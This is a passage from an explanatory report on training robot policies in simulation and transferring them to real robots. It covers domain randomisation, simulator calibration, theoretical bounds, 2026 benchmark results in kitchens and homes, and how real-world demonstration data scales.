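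Next, Peng and colleagues trained policies with one kind of variation removed from each. Success on the real robot fell to 64% with the arm's masses fixed, 48% with the puck's friction fixed, 29% with the delay fixed and 25% without sensor noise. Varying the delay and adding sensor noise therefore seem to have mattered more than varying the masses and friction. That order might not hold for another robot, because it depends on where the simulator is least accurate, and Peng and colleagues had deliberately done little to calibrate theirs.

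With a packet of crisps taped under the puck, the arm still succeeded 91% of the time. But the task allowed a large error. The puck was 13 cm wide and counted as delivered if it ended within 7 cm of the target, whereas a gripper closing on a mug may have a margin of only a few millimetres.

### OpenAI's block-turning hand

Turning a block in one hand leaves much less room for error, because the fingers constantly let go and take hold again, and a mistake can drop the block. In OpenAI's test, the hand had to turn the block to one target position after another. A trial ended when the hand dropped the block, spent 80 seconds on one target or reached 50 targets in a row. Sixteen cameras tracked markers on the fingertips. They also tracked markers on the block, except in a version that located it with three ordinary cameras.

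Andrychowicz and colleagues varied the simulated block's size by up to 5%, its mass by up to 50% and friction by up to 30%. They also added rough imitations of effects the simulator didn't model, including slack in the motors, delayed commands, lost markers and small random pushes on the block.

| Task | Median in simulation | Median on the real hand | Range over ten real trials |
|---|---|---|---|
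| Block with markers | 50 | 13 | 1 to 50 |
| Block with markers, wrist locked | 50 | 28.5 | 9 to 50 |
| Block seen by ordinary cameras | 33 | 11.5 | 1 to 46 |
| Eight-sided prism with markers | 30 | 5 | 1 to 27 |

Randomisation narrowed the reality gap but did not close it. In simulation, the median trial with the block reached the maximum possible number of turns, but the real hand usually failed after about a dozen. It most often failed by dropping the block while tilting the wrist, which explains why locking the wrist helped.

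Five policies, each trained with different kinds of variation, then took turns on the same hand, so that wear would affect them all alike.

| Training | Median number of targets in a row |
|---|---|
| All variation | 13 |
| No sensor noise | 8.5 |
| No variation in physics | 2 |
| No imitations of unmodelled effects | 2 |
| No variation at all | 0 |

Sensor noise made less difference here than for the puck, probably because the marker system was very precise. When ordinary cameras located the block, leaving out the noise cut the median from 11.5 to 3.5.

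All this variation made training much slower. The policy needed about 3 years of simulated practice to learn the task in one fixed simulator and about 100 years to do equally well in the randomised ones. OpenAI's computers simulated the 100 years in about 50 hours.

A policy without memory reached a median of only 3.5 targets on the real hand. These trials were run on a different date from those with memory, and the hand often broke and needed repairs, so the hardware could explain part of the difference. But the policy without memory also did worse in simulation, where nothing wears out. And after the policy with memory had handled a simulated block for five seconds, its memory could be used to predict with 80% accuracy whether the block was larger or smaller than average.

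### Automatic domain randomisation

Engineers had chosen these ranges manually, over months of trial and error. A year later, in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) ran the original policy again after OpenAI had modified the hand. The median number of targets reached fell from 13 to 2, and retraining with the same ranges didn't help.

Their solution was automatic domain randomisation, which widens the range of each setting, such as friction in the cup example, as the policy improves.

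1. Training starts in a single simulator, calibrated to the real robot. Every range has zero width, so friction runs from 0.45 to 0.45.
2. From time to time, the program picks one setting and one end of its range, for example the upper limit of friction. It fixes friction at that limit and draws all the other settings from their current ranges.
3. The policy attempts the task in this simulator, and the program adds the score to a list for that limit.
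4. When the list is long enough, the program averages the scores. If the average is above a high threshold, it moves the limit outwards by a small step, perhaps to 0.47. If the average is below a low threshold, it moves the limit back inwards. It then clears the list.
5. Between these tests, the policy trains on settings drawn from all the current ranges.

The ranges therefore grow only as fast as the policy's skill, so it always practises on problems it can mostly solve. This saves training time as well as tuning. When Akkaya and colleagues trained policies from scratch on fixed ranges, all of them learned more slowly than policies trained on growing ranges, and those with the widest ranges took longest.

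On the block task, a policy trained this way reached 13.3 targets on average on the real hand, compared with 2.7 for a policy trained for the same time with the hand-chosen ranges. In simulation, the two scored almost the same, 40.5 and 42.5 respectively. Much longer training raised the average on the real hand to 32 and the median to 42.

The method also trained the vision system, where its benefit was especially clear. A network trained on images without randomisation estimated the orientation of the Rubik's Cube with an average error of 4 degrees in simulation and 129 degrees in reality. With randomisation, the average error was 6.5 degrees in simulation and 7.8 degrees in reality.

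### How well the hand solved a Rubik's Cube

The finished system turned the faces of a Rubik's Cube with one hand. Ordinary software worked out the solution, so the policy only had to rotate the top face or flip the cube to bring another face to the top. In most tests, sensors inside a modified cube measured the angles of its faces, while cameras tracked its position.

Akkaya and colleagues gave each policy ten trials, all with the same sequence of 43 moves. To save time, they started each trial with a solved cube and had the hand scramble it, which is as difficult as solving it because the moves are the same in reverse. A trial ended if the hand dropped the cube or spent about two minutes on one move.

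| Policy | Face angles from | First 22 moves completed | All 43 moves completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-chosen ranges, two weeks | Sensors in the cube | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Automatic, two weeks | Sensors in the cube | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Automatic, months | Sensors in the cube | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Automatic, months, best policy | Sensors in the cube | 6 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| The same best policy | Cameras only | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

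These are the source of the usual summary that the hand solved easy scrambles 60% of the time and the hardest ones 20%. An easy scramble here takes 15 quarter turns to solve, while the hardest take 26, which is the most any position can require and more than almost all positions need. If every move were equally reliable, each would have succeeded about 96 to 98% of the time, but even a small chance of failure adds up over 43 moves.

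The best policy had trained on ranges nearly three times as wide, on average, as those the policy with hand-chosen ranges could handle. Akkaya and colleagues conclude that wider ranges transfer better, and the overall pattern supports this. But the two policies that trained for months had ranges of almost equal width, and one completed an average of 26.8 moves while the other completed 17.8. Further training may have helped in other ways, or the difference may be due to chance, since each policy had only ten trials.

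The policy also seems to have learned about the particular cube while handling it. In simulated tests, the first flip took about 1.6 seconds longer than later ones, which averaged 4 seconds. Erasing the policy's memory partway through slowed the hand again, and so did a sudden change in the physics. The real hand could still turn the cube when it wore a rubber glove or when someone prodded the cube with a toy giraffe, but nobody counted how often it succeeded.

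This took roughly 13,000 years of simulated practice. Domain randomisation is still in use, and *EigenDEXplore* (2026) applies it to a simulated hand that turns a large cube.

### Fitting the simulator to the real robot

Automatic domain randomisation widens the ranges according to what the policy can manage, without checking them against the real robot after the first calibration. A method called SimOpt uses runs on the real robot to adjust the distribution of simulator settings. In *Closing the Sim-to-Real Loop*, Chebotar, Handa and colleagues (2018) start with a rough guess at this distribution and train a policy on it. They run the policy a few times on the real robot and many times in simulators with different settings, and measure how far each simulated run departs from the real ones. The program then shifts the distribution towards the settings that matched best, but only by a limited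 amount each time, because the policy might behave unpredictably in very different conditions. They retrain the policy and repeat the cycle.

One of their tasks was to swing a peg on a soft rope into a hole. It would be hard to measure how such a rope bends, but SimOpt needs only a record of where the peg went in the real attempt, not whether the attempt succeeded. Chebotar and colleagues report that the policies worked on a real robot after very few real trials, both for this task and for opening a drawer with a different arm.

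BayRn, a method from 2021, uses the real results more directly. According to He and Xu, it tunes the distribution by Bayesian optimisation of the reward earned on the real robot. Bayesian optimisation uses the scores from earlier choices to decide which one to try next, so it suits cases where only a few tests are practical. BayRn therefore tunes for performance on the real task, which is what the engineers want. A simulator could in principle match the robot's movements closely and still be wrong about the one contact that decides the task. The disadvantage of BayRn is that someone has to score the real attempts.

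Both methods are harder to call "zero-shot" because, although the policy trains only in simulation, data from the real robot has shaped the simulators.

### When the ranges are wrong

If the ranges are too narrow, the real robot's properties may fall outside them. Peng and colleagues' puck experiment shows this in the extreme case, where a range is a single value.

If the randomisation ranges are too wide, many of the simulated tasks may be impossible. In one of Chebotar and colleagues' trial distributions, the peg was often too big for the hole or the rope too short to reach it. The policy learns nothing useful from such attempts, and they can make it too cautious. OpenAI's block task gave 5 points for reaching a target and took away 20 for dropping the block. If lifting a cup were scored the same way, an attempt would be worth making only if its chance of success were above 80%. If a quarter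 of the simulated cups were too slippery for any gripper and the policy couldn't recognise them before lifting, it could succeed at most 75% of the time. It would then do best never to lift a cup, even though it could easily manage some of them.

Some methods deliberately train cautious policies by optimising for the worst draws of the simulation parameters instead of the average. He and Xu consider this worthwhile when failure is expensive and conditions are unknown, but wasteful otherwise. They also say that engineers still choose randomisation ranges largely by experience. Language models can now propose these ranges, and by 2024 one such system, DrEureka, had matched configurations designed by people.

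Randomisation cannot cover other errors because the simulator has no setting for them. Tan and colleagues first simulated their robot's motors with a standard formula in which turning force grows in proportion to current. The simulated robot walked well, but the real one often sank down or couldn't lift its feet, because a real motor's force levels off at high currents. Varying the numbers in the formula would not have reproduced this levelling off. They replaced the formula, added the robot's measured delays to the simulator, and weighed the robot's parts individually. They also randomised the physics, but He and Xu cite the work as evidence that randomisation alone was not enough.

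A larger four-legged robot had the same problem in *Learning agile and dynamic motor skills for legged robots* (2019). Policies trained with an idealised motor model, or with one that engineers had hand-tuned for more than a week, made the robot fall before it took a step. The robot walked when the policy was trained with a neural network that had learned the motors' behaviour from real measurements. Engineers still work on such models, for example in *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion for a Heavy Hydraulic Robot Using an Actuator Model* (2026).

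Random pushes in simulation can stand in for some effects the simulator leaves out, and they seem to have helped OpenAI's block-turning hand. But Andrychowicz and colleagues also saw the block catch on a screw hole that was missing from the simulated hand, and a random push imitates a snag poorly. The hand failed almost completely with a ball, perhaps because the researchers had not varied any of the simulator's settings for rolling.

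Touch may be the hardest sense to transfer this way. He and Xu expect randomisation to work less well for touch than for vision because simulators model contact physics incorrectly, but they know of no controlled study that has tested this.

### What theory can guarantee

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, prove a limit on how much a policy can lose by training only in simulation. They define the gap as the difference in total reward, on the real robot, between the best possible policy and the one that domain randomisation produces. Suppose there are M simulators, the task lasts H steps, and the robot can get from any situation to any other in at most D steps on average. Then, up to a constant factor,

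gap ≤ D√(M³ H log(MH)).

The worst possible gap is H, which means losing everything at every step. Because the bound grows roughly with the square root of H, the loss per step shrinks as the task gets longer. The policy can use the early steps to find out which simulator the real world resembles and then act accordingly, as the gripper does when it tests a cup before lifting it. If every pair of simulators differs clearly in at least one situation, the gap grows more slowly, with powers of log H. For a policy without memory, the loss per step may not shrink at all in the worst case.

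The proof relies on three strong assumptions. One of the simulators must match the real world exactly, so the proof doesn't cover the screw hole or the wrongly modelled motor. Training must find the best possible policy, but wide randomisation ranges can make it fail in practice. The robot must be able to recover from any situation, so the proof doesn't apply if it can smash a glass. Chen and colleagues show that without this last assumption the gap can grow in proportion to H.

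The bound also gives little information about short tasks. With the four cups, D = 10 and a constant factor of 1, it falls below the worst possible gap only after about 81,000 steps, which would take the block-turning hand nearly two hours at 12 decisions per second.

Real ranges are continuous, so M is infinite, and the bound instead divides by the probability that a random draw lands close to the real world. A policy with a good average score may still do badly in the simulators that resemble the real world. The smaller their share of the draws, the worse the policy can do in them without much effect on its average. If Peng and colleagues had doubled the range of each of their 95 settings, a draw close to reality could have become 2⁹⁵ times less likely, which would have made the bound worthless.

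Yet OpenAI's robot hand performed better in reality as its randomisation ranges widened. The bound covers the worst case, in which a policy fails in exactly the simulators that resemble the real robot. A policy that has learned to adapt to nearly every simulator it was trained on does not have this weakness, and the wider ranges may have covered the real hand's physics for the first time.

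## How well do robots trained in simulation now perform in the real world?

OpenAI's robot hand worked at one bench, handling one object at a time. By 2026, researchers were training general-purpose policies in simulation and testing them on several tasks, sometimes in several rooms. Policies trained without real demonstrations of their tasks succeeded in 25% to 88% of real trials. The tasks differ too much to rank the policies by these figures, but some experiments show which kinds of simulated training help and how much success depends on the room.

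### What to vary in the simulator

Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation*, used more than 10,000 real trials to compare five kinds of variation in simulated training data. They trained OpenVLA-OFT on simulated demonstrations of five tabletop tasks, 100 per task, with a single camera. One version of the data kept the surroundings the same in every demonstration, while the others varied the background, the lighting, the stray objects on the table, the table's height or the camera's position. They then tested the policies on a real two-armed robot, using three tablecloths, three light positions, up to eight stray objects, and some objects and positions that were new to the policy.

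| What varied in training | Ring a bell | Place a cup | Hit a block with a hammer | Stack two bowls | Place two bottles | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.7% | 5.4% | 0.0% | 26.2% | 1.5% | 7.2% |
| Stray objects | 3.1% | 6.9% | 0.0% | 27.3% | 4.6% | 8.4% |
| Lighting | 12.3% | 8.6% | 4.6% | 31.5% | 7.3% | 12.9% |
| Background | 11.5% | 10.2% | 2.7% | 40.4% | 12.3% | 15.4% |
| Camera position | 23.5% | 17.5% | 4.6% | 42.3% | 16.2% | 20.8% |
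| Table height | 36.9% | 24.8% | 6.5% | 49.6% | 15.4% | 26.6% |
| All five | 49.7% | 41.0% | 11.5% | 63.1% | 23.8% | 37.8% |

The two spatial factors, table height and camera position, helped most. This is a little surprising, because the listed real test conditions include tablecloths, lights, objects and positions on the table, but not table heights or camera positions. One explanation is that a real camera never sits exactly where the simulated one did, so a policy trained with a fixed camera would misjudge distances in every trial, whatever the tablecloth. Jin and colleagues suggest that spatial variation teaches the policy to link camera images more closely to its movements.

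The order might change if the factors varied over different ranges in training, since a factor that varies only slightly can't help much. But the order is consistent with simulated tests by Fei and colleagues, in which moving the camera hurt OpenVLA-OFT's performance far more than changing the background.

Changing the simulated camera position at every time step, instead of once per demonstration, raised real-world success rates by about 6 percentage points on average. Changing the background at every time step helped about as much. More realistic images also helped, up to a point, and made more difference than realistic gravity and friction.

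Reinforcement learning had a larger effect. Jin and colleagues started with a slightly modified policy that succeeded in 5.6% of real trials. Reinforcement learning in an unvaried simulator raised this to 33.4%, and with randomisation it reached 42.8%. The policy learned to recover from its own mistakes during this training, which may explain much of the gain.

Even the best policy, which averaged 70.8% success in simulation, did much worse in reality. Three tasks accounted for nearly all of the drop. Success at stacking bowls fell only from 68% to 65%, but success with the hammer fell from 72% to 16%. The gap between simulation and reality can therefore vary widely between tasks, even with the same robot and training method.

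A much smaller experiment also suggests that spatial variation is important. In *AffordSim*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) generate simulated demonstrations in which the robot grips each object in a way that suits the next step, such as holding a mug by its body so that its handle can go over a hook. They trained π0.5 and three other policies to put a banana on a plate, leaving out one kind of variation at a time, and tested each policy in ten real trials per setting.

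| What varied in training | π0.5 | All four policies |
|---|---|---|
| Background, object position and lighting | 5 of 10 | 12 of 40 |
| No variation in lighting | 4 of 10 | 11 of 40 |
| No background replacement | 3 of 10 | 7 of 40 |
| No variation in object position | 1 of 10 | 2 of 40 |

π0.5 succeeded in 50% of trials with everything varied, 30% without background replacement and 10% without position variation. With ten trials each, the drop from 50% to 30% is only two fewer successes and could easily be chance. The effect of position variation is more convincing because the other policies show it too. Together, the four policies succeeded 12 times with everything varied and only twice without position variation.

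The policies had some prior exposure to the test room, because Li and colleagues built simulated backgrounds from 10 to 20 photographs of the real workspace. Random textures worked nearly as well, with 4 successes out of 10 for π0.5, so the photographs may not have been essential.

Harder tasks brought π0.5's average down to 10 successes in 40 real trials (25%) across four tasks: placing the banana, putting a cup on a shelf, pouring from a scoop and hanging up a mug. In simulation, with the background and lighting fixed, it had averaged 64% on the same tasks. Its developers had already trained it on real robots, which gave it an advantage over a policy trained purely in simulation.

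### SimVLA in kitchens

The robots in those two studies stood at a table. In *SimVLA*, Baik and Lee (2026) gave a two-armed robot on wheels longer jobs, such as finding a mug, driving to it, picking it up, finding the sink and putting the mug in it. The policy started from a model pretrained on images and text and learned all its robot skills in simulation, without teleoperation.

Its training data came from three sources. First, scripts broke each task into steps such as searching, grasping and placing, and a motion planner worked out the movements. This produced about 200,000 demonstrations, or nearly 2,800 hours, in 100 generated houses. Second, the simulator produced about a million questions and answers about these scenes, such as how far a bowl was from the robot. Third, the partly trained policy attempted tasks in other simulated homes, and Baik and Lee added 460 hours of these attempts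 to the data.

They randomised almost everything in the simulated kitchens.

| Part of the simulation | What varied |
|---|---|
| Kitchen | Five layouts, 33 wall materials and 18 floor materials; cabinet heights mostly within 6 cm of 85 cm |
| Objects | 80 mugs, 40 bowls and 20 bottles; mass from 0.1 to 0.5 kg; proportions, colour, friction and balance |
| Robot | Starting place and direction, friction, and how strongly the motors respond |
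| Camera | Position, typically by about 3 cm, and angle, by up to 5 degrees |
| Light | Brightness from about a third to nearly three times the usual level; warm to bluish colour |

The real-world tests took place in a mock kitchen, a pantry and one real home. For comparison, Baik and Lee fine-tuned π0.5 on 200 real demonstrations of each task, all recorded in the mock kitchen.

| Test conditions | SimVLA | π0.5 with 200 real demonstrations |
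|---|---|---|
| Mock kitchen, as in the demonstrations (five tasks) | 38 of 100 | 58 of 100 |
| Mock kitchen, furniture and objects moved (five tasks) | 41 of 100 | 26 of 100 |
| Mock kitchen, new backgrounds and lighting (five tasks) | 35 of 100 | 37 of 100 |
| Pantry (three tasks) | 26 of 60 | 3 of 60 |
| Real home (two tasks) | 9 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

The policy trained on real data easily outperformed SimVLA in the mock kitchen, where the demonstrations were collected, but almost always failed in the pantry. On the three tasks SimVLA attempted in both places (putting a mug, a bowl and a bottle in the sink), it succeeded 26 times out of 60 in each.

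This is strong evidence that varied simulated kitchens can prepare a robot better than many recordings from one real kitchen. Real recordings from many kitchens might have worked as well or better, so it doesn't show that simulated data is better in general. Figure and Sunday both relied on varied human recordings for their tests in new homes.

Baik and Lee's main measure is "task progress", which gives partial credit, and SimVLA averaged 54.4% on it in the mock kitchen. The table above counts only finished tasks, but the partial scores help show where the robot failed. In the pantry, they imply that it failed about as often at grasping the object (18 of 60 trials) as at putting it in the sink after picking it up (16 trials).

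Putting a bowl in a drawer was the hardest task, with 16 successes in 60 trials across the three mock-kitchen conditions. The robot has to pick up the bowl, grasp the drawer's handle, pull the drawer open, put the bowl in and close it. Baik and Lee note that if the robot turns slightly too far, the gripper no longer lines up with the handle. In new simulated kitchens, a version of SimVLA had completed this task 70% of the time.

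The policy's own practice attempts seem to have been especially valuable. Without them, SimVLA finished 14 of 100 trials in the mock kitchen instead of 38. These attempts include missed grasps and badly parked bases, which are rare in scripted demonstrations. DAgger uses the same idea, but here no person had to supply the corrections.

### Other policies tested in real rooms

Several other groups tested policies in 2026 without collecting real demonstrations for them. *MolmoB0T* (2026) describes a vision-language-action model trained on 1.7 million simulated demonstrations. In *FetchMan* (2026), Rayyan, Li and colleagues taught a humanoid to walk to a bowl and pick it up. The policy in *Supply Geometry, Learn Execution* (2026) receives a geometric description of the scene. *Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer of World-Action Models from Synthetic Priors* (2026) uses a model that predicts future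 camera images as well as actions.

| Source | Job | Successes in reality |
|---|---|---|
| *Supply Geometry, Learn Execution* | Grasping task with new layouts | 21 of 24 (88%) |
| *MolmoB0T* | Picking up objects and placing them, in four settings | 95 of 120 (79%) |
| Rayyan and colleagues | Walking to a bowl and picking it up, in new scenes | 22 of 30 (73%) |
| *Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer of World-Action Models from Synthetic Priors* | Several tasks with one arm | 35% on average |

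The policy with the highest success rate also had the most help, because it was given a geometric description. This removes much of the difficulty of interpreting images, but in a home another system would have to produce the description accurately. The test was also small, and its designers call it a feasibility study.

The result in *MolmoB0T* is perhaps more important, because its policy worked from camera images and was trained without any data from a real robot. In the same 120 trials, a version of π0.5 whose training included more than 10,000 hours of real-world data succeeded 39% of the time. Part of the advantage probably comes from the new model's design. A model with the same design as π0, trained only on simulated data, succeeded 46.5% of the time, which was still significantly better than the original π0.

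Training on more simulated demonstrations improved this policy's real-world performance, but adding more simulated houses had little effect when the number of demonstrations stayed the same. This seems to conflict with Xie and colleagues' finding that more training environments narrowed the gap between familiar and new places. However, the several rooms in each simulated house and the policy's vision model, which was pretrained on a wide range of images, may have already supplied the variety that more houses would have added. Each real-world result in this comparison also comes from only 30 attempts.

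The robot did much worse at opening doors. It grasped the handle in 4 of 9 trials and opened the door in 2, although hardware faults contributed to the failures.

Rayyan and colleagues trained a humanoid to copy simulated demonstrations, but increasing their number from 50,000 to 150,000 left its success rate in simulation at 67%. The script that produced the demonstrations used information unavailable to the policy to switch between steps such as reaching and lifting, and the robot often tried to grasp the bowl from too far away. Reinforcement learning with a simple reward for success raised the success rate from 67% to 83% in simulation and from 57% to 73% in the real world.

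They also found two design changes that lowered success moderately in simulation but made the policy fail on the real robot. One replaced the pretrained vision model, and the other made the policy output absolute joint positions instead of changes from the current position. The altered policies succeeded 42% and 45% of the time in simulation, but neither fetched a bowl in ten real trials. In a smaller comparison, *SO-101 Bench* (2026) ran five policies on the same 45 layouts in simulation and reality, and all five did better in simulation.

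### Making the simulator more accurate

Engineers can reduce a simulator's errors instead of teaching a policy to tolerate them. In system identification, they measure how the real robot moves and adjust the simulator to match.

Baik and Lee used both methods. They sent the same commands to the real arms and to 4,096 simulated robots with different settings, and kept the settings that best matched the real arms. They then replayed ten movements they had not used for fitting. The simulated hand was on average 83 mm from the real one with the default settings and 13 mm with the fitted settings. An error of 13 mm is still more than the margin for grasping many mugs, but a policy can correct some of it using camera images of the hand. Baik and Lee measured only how well the movements matched, so it isn't known how many more tasks the robot finished as a result.

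Engineers can also copy a particular room into the simulator. The RialTo system starts with a scan of the real scene and a few real demonstrations, then trains the policy in the copy by reinforcement learning. According to He and Xu, this raised success by more than 67 percentage points over plain imitation across eight tasks. SplatSim focuses on how the scene looks, representing it as a cloud of small coloured blobs that are fitted to photographs and can be displayed from any angle. Policies trained on these images succeeded 86% of the time in the real world, compared with 97.5% for policies trained on real data.

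A simulated copy of a real place is most useful for training a robot to work in that place. *TabletopGen* (2025), for example, describes building a simulated scene from a photograph of a real table, generating 2,000 demonstrations for each task and then testing the robot at the same table. A household robot could in principle scan its new kitchen and practise in the copy overnight. However, a scan doesn't show how heavy the pans are or how stiffly a drawer opens, so objects in the copy could move differently from the real ones even if they look the same.

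Co-training means training one policy on simulated and real data together. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried it in *LeHome* on three household tasks with a pair of cheap arms. They trained two kinds of policy on ten real demonstrations per task, then trained both again with simulated demonstrations added.

| Task | Real data only | Real and simulated data |
|---|---|---|
| Folding a garment | 4 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
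| Assembling a burger | 3 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Wiping a surface | 2 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| All three | 9 of 60 (15%) | 30 of 60 (50%) |

Both kinds of policy improved on every task, so the overall gain is unlikely to be chance. But ten demonstrations is very little real data, so almost any useful addition might have helped, and the gain could be much smaller for a developer with thousands of real recordings. The result is still encouraging because cloth is hard to simulate, and the real demonstrations may have corrected some of the simulator's errors.

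### Why balance transfers more readily than handling objects

Simulation works especially well for teaching robots to walk. He and Xu describe a policy for a four-legged robot that trained by controlling thousands of simulated copies at once. It took under four minutes to learn to cross flat ground and about twenty to learn to cross rough ground, and it then worked on the real robot.

Rayyan and colleagues give two reasons for the difference. A walking robot usually touches only the floor, with its feet, so the simulator has few contacts to model accurately. The policy also needs few inputs, mainly joint positions and body motion, so it can often work without camera images, which removes the visual part of the reality gap.

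The robot's body also stays the same wherever it goes. Engineers can measure its weight and motors once, as Tan and colleagues did, and use those measurements for every home, but they can't weigh each home's dishes in advance. A walking policy can also estimate some unknowns, such as how slippery the floor is, from the robot's last few movements. One system described by He and Xu adapts this way within a fraction of a second.

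Figure's humanoid takes advantage of this difference. *Introducing Helix 02* describes System 0, a controller for balance and movement trained entirely in simulation. It practised copying more than 1,000 hours of human movement in over 200,000 parallel environments, with extensive domain randomisation. It receives the robot's joint positions and body motion, but no images, and sends commands to the motors 1,000 times a second. A separate policy, System 1, uses camera images and fingertip sensor readings to set the target joint positions.

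System 0 handles only balance and movement. For household chores, Helix 02 also needed data collected where the robot would work, so the balance controller's success doesn't show that the robot's handling skills came from simulation. When the robot carries a bowl across the kitchen, System 0 keeps the robot upright while System 1 controls its grip on the bowl. Figure's four-minute dishwasher video shows the two systems working together through 61 separate actions, but the company doesn't report how often the robot falls or drops a dish.

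FetchMan divides control similarly, using a ready-made controller for the legs. This made training manageable, since the policy issues 15 commands instead of controlling 29 joints directly. But it also means the policy can't change how the robot balances, so the robot can't brace itself before lifting something heavy.

Object handling can also transfer well when the objects vary little. When the humanoid started within reach of the bowl, it picked the bowl up in 79% of simulated trials and 77% of real ones. With only 22 real trials, the true difference could be larger, but there was no sign of a serious gap. The range of objects and contacts a household robot has to handle seems to be a bigger problem than grasping itself.

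Cloth is among the worst cases for sim-to-real transfer, partly because a camera can't show how stretchy or slippery it is. In a 2018 experiment described by He and Xu, a policy trained in randomised simulations succeeded in about 90% of attempts at its easiest cloth task, but only about 40% at diagonal folding and 47% at hanging. He and Xu conclude that the policy had learned to see the cloth and make roughly the right movement, but had not learned how the material behaves.

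### From laboratory rooms to homes

The case for training robots in simulation is now strong for picking up rigid objects in a laboratory. A policy trained without real-world recordings can outperform one trained on thousands of hours of them, and it can work in more than one room. But success rates of 40% to 80% on short tasks are still far below what a factory would accept.

Robots trained in simulation have been tested much less in homes. Baik and Lee's study includes only one home, with 20 trials. SimVLA put a mug in the sink in 6 of 10 trials and poured from a bottle into a mug in 3 of 10. The true success rate across both tasks in that home could plausibly be anywhere from about 23% to 68%, and another home might be much easier or harder. None of these simulation-trained policies has been tested in a way comparable to Figure's trial of Helix 2.5, which covered 30 homes.

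The choice of tasks also favours simulation. Baik and Lee tested only rigid objects, and *MolmoB0T* covers only rigid objects and hinged or sliding ones, such as doors and drawers, because the simulator had to reproduce them accurately. Simulators are poor at reproducing clothes folding, the chore for which Sunday reports 99% success in new homes. Success with mugs and bowls therefore gives little reason to expect success with laundry, food or a bag of rubbish.

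*MolmoB0T* doesn't treat simulation as a replacement for all real data, and says that reliable use may require recordings from the place where the robot will work, including its failures and people's corrections. Simulation could provide most of the practice with objects that are easy to model, while people record the jobs that no script can demonstrate.

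## What kinds of real-world data help a robot cope with new homes?

Recording demonstrations on real robots is slow, so developers have to choose what to record. A team with time for 1,600 demonstrations of towel folding could record them all in one room or 50 in each of 32 homes. It could also record other chores, film people at work or let the robot practise. More places and more kinds of data mostly help a robot cope with unfamiliar homes, while practice mostly makes it more reliable at chores it has already learned.

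### More places or more demonstrations?

Lin, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, compared these options for single tasks. They recorded demonstrations with a hand-held gripper, so they could work almost anywhere without bringing a robot. Most of their experiments involved either pouring water from a bottle into a mug or placing a computer mouse on a mat. Testers gave each step of a task up to three points and scaled the total so that a perfect score was 1.

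They trained policies on data from up to 32 places, each with a different bottle or mouse, and tested them in eight new places with new objects. The shortfall from a perfect score fell roughly as a power law,

1 − score ≈ βNᵅ,

where N is the number of training places and β and α are constants fitted to the results, with α below zero. With 32 places, the mouse policy scored 0.93. Lin and colleagues predict that it would take 1,191 places to reach 0.99, which implies that each doubling removes about 30% of the remaining shortfall. They did not test this prediction, and they fitted the curve to only six points. The formula also lets the shortfall shrink towards zero, although some failures may have nothing to do with the number of places.

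Extra demonstrations in the same places soon stopped helping.

| Training places, each with its own object | Total demonstrations at which scores levelled off | Demonstrations per place |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 400 | 50 |
| 16 | 800 | 50 |
| 32 | 1,600 | 50 |

This makes sense because the fifty-first recording in a kitchen shows much the same counter, light and mug as the first fifty. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that harder tasks might need more than 50.

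Robots coped better with new objects than with new places. When the place stayed the same, training on eight objects was enough to score above 0.8 with unfamiliar ones. Recording several objects in each place helped when there were few places, but made almost no difference once there were 16.

Lin and colleagues then collected 50 demonstrations in each of 32 places for two more tasks, folding a towel and unplugging a charger. Four people collected all the data in one afternoon. In eight new places, the policies succeeded 87.5% of the time with towels and 90% with chargers, compared with 85% for pouring and 92.5% for the mouse task. Each rate comes from about 40 trials. The towel task was only a single fold from left to right, much less than Figure's robot had to do with four towels and a basket.

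These results also depended on a large collection of images, which other researchers had used to pretrain the policies' vision model. When Lin and colleagues trained the same vision network from scratch, the pouring score fell from 0.90 to 0.03. So thirty-two places were enough only because the policy could already interpret images fairly well.

They also found that a policy's error in predicting actions often did not correspond to its performance on the real robot. This is another reason for caution about Figure's scaling curve, which measures prediction error.

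### What π0.5 learned from 104 locations

Physical Intelligence used a single model, π0.5, for longer chores such as clearing dishes or making a bed, and trained it on six main sources of data.

| Source | Contents |
|---|---|
| Mobile robots in homes | About 400 hours of chores in about 100 homes |
| Fixed arms in homes | Recordings from lighter robots that staff could carry into a wider range of homes |
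| Robots in laboratories | Many tasks and robot types, including folding shirts and grinding coffee |
| Web data | Image captions, questions about images, and the locations of objects |
| Step labels | Written descriptions of the next step, such as "pick up the pillow" |
| Verbal coaching | Experts telling a robot which step to do next |

In the first stage of π0.5's training, 97.6% of the examples came from sources other than mobile robots doing household chores. A second stage specialised the model for those robots. In use, π0.5 writes the next step in words, then generates about a second of movement to carry it out. Only about 11% of the examples used to teach mobile robots to choose their next step came from coaching, but the model performed significantly worse without them.

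Physical Intelligence tested the robot in three real homes that were not in the training data. The robot had to put dishes in a sink, an item in a drawer and clothes in a laundry basket, with ten trials per task in each home. The company reports consistent success, but it measured the share of points earned rather than the share of chores finished. The company also used the fourth task below in mock homes.

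| Task | How the robot earned points | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Four dishes into the sink | 1 for picking up each dish, 1 for putting each in the sink | 8 |
| One item into a drawer | 1 each for picking it up, opening the drawer, putting it in and closing the drawer | 4 |
| One garment into a basket | 1 each for picking it up, getting it into or onto the basket, and getting it fully inside | 3 |
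| Making a bed | 1 for straightening the blanket, 1 for each of two pillows, 1 for a very neat blanket, 1 for very neat pillows | 5 |

A robot that puts three dishes in the sink and drops the fourth on the way scores 7 out of 8, or 88%, but Figure's all-or-nothing rule would count the trial as a failure. A robot that did this every time would average 88% without ever finishing the chore. The bed score can also understate success, since a slightly untidy bed with the blanket and pillows in place scores only 60%, although many households would consider it made. Physical Intelligence also left out trials that it cancelled because of robot faults or lack of time, so the scores don't measure how often the hardware failed.

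To test how much the number of homes mattered, the company trained versions of the model on mobile-robot data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations, keeping the number of distinct training samples the same. Across the four tasks in unfamiliar mock homes, scores generally rose with the number of locations.

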